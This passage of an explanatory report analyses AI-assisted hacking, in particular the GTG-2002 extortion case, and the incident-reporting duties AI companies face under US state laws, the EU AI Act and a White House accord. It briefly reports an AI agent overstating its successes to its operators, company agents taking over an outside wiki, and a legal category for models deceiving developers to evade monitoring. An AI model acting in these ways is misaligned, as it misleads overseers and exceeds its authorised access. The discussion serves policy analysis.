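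Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the report, gives the 31% figure alongside the claim that AI is speeding up attacks "from months to hours". However, the report's data offer another explanation: organisations left more flaws unfixed, which would lead to more break-ins even if no attacker used AI. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% the year before. The typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix, and the median time to finish rose from 32 to 43 days.

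Ransomware rose from 44% to 48% of cases, and the share involving a supplier or other outside company rose from 30% to 48%. Verizon traces many of the well-known supplier breaches of 2025 to basic problems, such as accounts without multi-factor authentication or with more access than they needed. It doesn't estimate how many of the breaches in its data involved AI.

Verizon's team had doubted for several years that attackers' use of AI would make a measurable difference. In 2026 it concluded that AI mainly helps attackers carry out known techniques faster and at larger scale. The typical technique the banned attackers sought help with already appeared in 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques found in one such program or none. This supports Dragos's finding that the attackers in Mexico did familiar things quickly, although Verizon's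 evidence on AI use comes from Anthropic, so it isn't a second, independent measurement.

Companies that investigate breaches also report growing use of AI. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026), attackers moved from experimenting with AI to using it routinely in 2025. The company says AI lets them work on more targets at once, but isn't an "easy button". Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise the threat. Its findings are also about how attackers work, and working faster doesn't necessarily mean succeeding more often.

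The timing of Verizon's data is another reason for caution. The breaches it covers happened between November 2024 and October 2025, a period that includes the extortion campaign and GTG-1002 but ends before the Mexican intrusions and the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Any large effect of those later attacks would first appear in the 2027 edition. Even then, Verizon would need a way to tell which breaches involved an agent, and most victims cannot see the attacker's conversations with an AI model.

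## What the law asks of an AI company whose model is used in a crime

The hacker behind the extortion campaign broke laws much older than AI agents. The breached organisations also had long-standing legal duties, because they had lost other people's data. Anthropic had neither stolen nor lost the data, and in August 2025 almost no law specified what it had to do. Several governments have since required AI companies to report serious incidents, but a theft like this one still wouldn't count under the American rules.

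### The hacker and the breached organisations

Using an AI agent doesn't give a hacker a legal defence. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer and take information from it, or to threaten to reveal that information unless the victim pays. The hacker chose the crime and directed the agent, so it makes little difference which of them typed the commands. The harder problem is finding the hacker, who was apparently outside the United States.

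A breached organisation's duties depend on what it lost and where it operates. American hospitals generally have to notify affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, and must also tell the federal health department. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation normally has 72 hours to inform its regulator, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. An American defence contractor that loses controlled technical information usually has 72 hours to tell the Defense Department. These duties are the same whether or not the attacker used AI.

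### Anthropic's duties in August 2025

American law doesn't generally require a company to report a customer's crime. There are exceptions, such as a federal rule that online services must report child sexual abuse material they find, but no such rule covered hacking or extortion. California and New York hadn't yet enacted their laws on AI incidents.

The EU came closest to having a relevant rule. Its requirements for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, less than four weeks before Anthropic's announcement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they applied to models released from that date, and the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Anthropic seems to have discovered the campaign in June, so the hacker must have been using an older model.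 Anthropic therefore almost certainly had no legal duty to report the case to anyone.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Deadline | Who receives the report | Would GTG-2002 qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |
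| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office | Probably |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | None | It has no known reporting duty |

Both states also require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

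### California and New York

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
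- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" is the only term that could cover a customer's extortion campaign. Its definition mentions extortion and theft, but it has two conditions that GTG-2002 doesn't meet.

One condition is that a single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000 each, the hacker would have received $8.5 million. Ransoms aren't the only cost of a breach, but even if the law treated all 17 attacks as one incident, the victims would have had to lose an average of about $59 million each to reach $1 billion.

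The other condition is that the model carried out the cyberattack, extortion or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The hacker in this case continued to direct the work. A more independent agent might meet this condition, but the developer still wouldn't have to report the attack unless it also caused enough harm.

California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Anthropic hasn't said which model the hacker used. The law encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

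New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of an incident. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Legislature, 2026), so it wouldn't cover even a catastrophe before then.

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, and a large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. But the text from the New York State Legislature gives victims no new right to sue over violations. It also lets a developer argue that someone else, such as the hacker in a case like this, was responsible for the harm.

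These definitions could change. New York's annual reports, which begin in 2028, can recommend changes to any part of the law. California will review each year which models and developers its law covers, but not how the law defines an incident.

### The European Union

The EU sets a much lower threshold for a serious incident. An incident qualifies if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report these incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models.

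GTG-2002 might qualify because of the stolen medical records. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and taking patients' files to blackmail a hospital would violate it. But this applies only if EU law protected the data, and Anthropic hasn't said whether any victims were in the EU. The other categories fit less well, because the hacker didn't encrypt the victims' files and Anthropic reported no lasting disruption of hospitals or emergency services.

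Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed it in 2025. The text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives companies five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which explicitly includes cyberattacks. A company has to report if its model's involvement led to the breach, or if it has good reason to suspect this. An agent stealing passwords and copying files from a hospital's network seems to fit that description well.

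It is less clear whether every serious cyberattack is reportable, because the Act's own list of harms doesn't mention cyberattacks and its definitions take precedence over the code's. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers high-risk AI systems, not the separate duty for general-purpose models.

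OpenAI has reported an incident that was harder to fit into the definition of a serious incident. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious harm to property. A company that reported the wiki incident would have little reason not to report the theft of patients' records.

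If Anthropic discovered a similar campaign today, it would have five days from learning of Claude's involvement to send an initial report. Anthropic took ten days to map the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so the report might be due halfway through such an investigation. The code allows for this by letting the company state what it doesn't yet know, update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

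The deadline starts only when the company learns that its model was involved, so it wouldn't help Anthropic find a hacker sooner. But companies that sign the code agree to look for incidents in police reports, news coverage and other outside sources. They also track near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If Anthropic had banned the hacker before any data left a victim's network, the case might have counted as a near miss.

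The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Commission's AI Office questioned both companies after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked about the companies' own agents hacking outside organisations, not about customers' crimes. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin as early as December 2026. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the hacking by the companies' agents. The AI Office also asked how the companies monitor the use of their models, which is closer to the problem in the extortion case.

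### The White House Accord

The US government has no comparable reporting rule, but it has a voluntary agreement with six companies, including Anthropic. President Trump and company leaders signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to control risks from their models, including cybersecurity risks. An internal team will check that the controls and detection systems work, an outside auditor will assess them, and a committee of independent board members will oversee the process.

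The companies have promised to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They are supposed to have minimum standards for their controls a month later, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. None of the published commitments requires a company to report a customer's crime to the government or warn the victims. An auditor could, however, examine whether Anthropic's classifiers would now catch a hacker like GTG-2002, which outsiders can't judge from the company's own reports.

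### Notice to victims

Neither the state laws nor the EU's code requires an AI company to tell an organisation that someone has used the company's model to steal from it. Under the code, the company has to describe the victims as well as it can in a report, but it sends that report to the AI Office. Breach-notification laws don't require the company to tell victims either, because they generally apply to organisations that have lost control of data they held, and the hacker hadn't broken into Anthropic.

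A warning matters most to a victim that doesn't know about the theft. Organisations that had received a ransom note already knew. But if Anthropic banned the hacker after the agent had copied a hospital's files and before the hacker sent the demand, the hospital might not have noticed the theft. Its patients might not have found out either, because a hospital's deadline for notifying them generally starts when it discovers the breach. Anthropic could have had a record of what the agent took.

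Anthropic's August 2025 documents don't mention any notice to victims, and its September 2026 report mentions notice in only one case. Across the 2026 cases, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so the authorities may have warned some victims.

Warning victims can be difficult. An investigator may have only an internet address and not know which organisation it belongs to. Claude overstated its successes in the GTG-1002 campaign, so a company that relied on an agent's summaries could warn people about break-ins that never happened. A hacker still inside the victim's network might also read the warning. These are good reasons to verify the information and contact the victim carefully, perhaps by telephone, but they don't justify leaving the victim uninformed.

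### Whether reporting should be mandatory

Public Citizen responded to the extortion case by calling for binding federal rules on AI companies. J.B. Branch, who works there on holding technology companies accountable, said the lack of such rules made the United States a prime target for these crimes. Branch wanted Congress to introduce "enforceable safeguards" but didn't specifically ask for incident reporting.

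California's legislature argued in the opening findings of SB 53 that timely reports would let the government monitor new dangers and respond to them. It said that not all developers were voluntarily providing consistent and sufficient information. It listed AI-enabled hacking among its concerns, although the law doesn't cover most hacking.

Anthropic disclosed the extortion case without having to, which makes it an awkward example for the argument that reporting should be mandatory. But Anthropic decided when to publish, which cases to include and what to leave out, and it apparently would have broken no law by keeping the whole campaign secret. If every AI company had to report such cases, a regulator could at least count them.

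Trump told reporters when he signed the accord that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, and hopes its reports will help other developers recognise similar activity. That position is compatible with mandatory reporting, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the bill became law.

One argument for voluntary disclosure is that a company can send a hacker's email addresses to other companies within hours, without first deciding whether the case meets a legal definition. Mandatory reporting wouldn't prevent this, but it could take investigators away from tracing accounts during the first few days. But a voluntary system has no deadline, and the public learned about GTG-2002 roughly two months after Anthropic seems to have found the hacker.

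Publishing details too early could warn a hacker or help others copy the attack. This is a good argument against immediate publication, but a weaker one against confidential reports to a government agency. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, but outside researchers couldn't use such reports to check a company's account.

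Reporting can also threaten users' privacy, especially if a company sends the government the conversations of someone it wrongly suspects. The risk depends on what the report must contain. California requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A final report under the EU's code contains much more, including the inputs that led to the harmful outputs, although companies can remove material where other EU laws require it.

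Companies may also hesitate to report because it could look like an admission of fault, but the EU's code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. A hospital that loses patients' records already has to report the breach under those rules, while the AI company whose agent helped take the records can usually choose whether to report.
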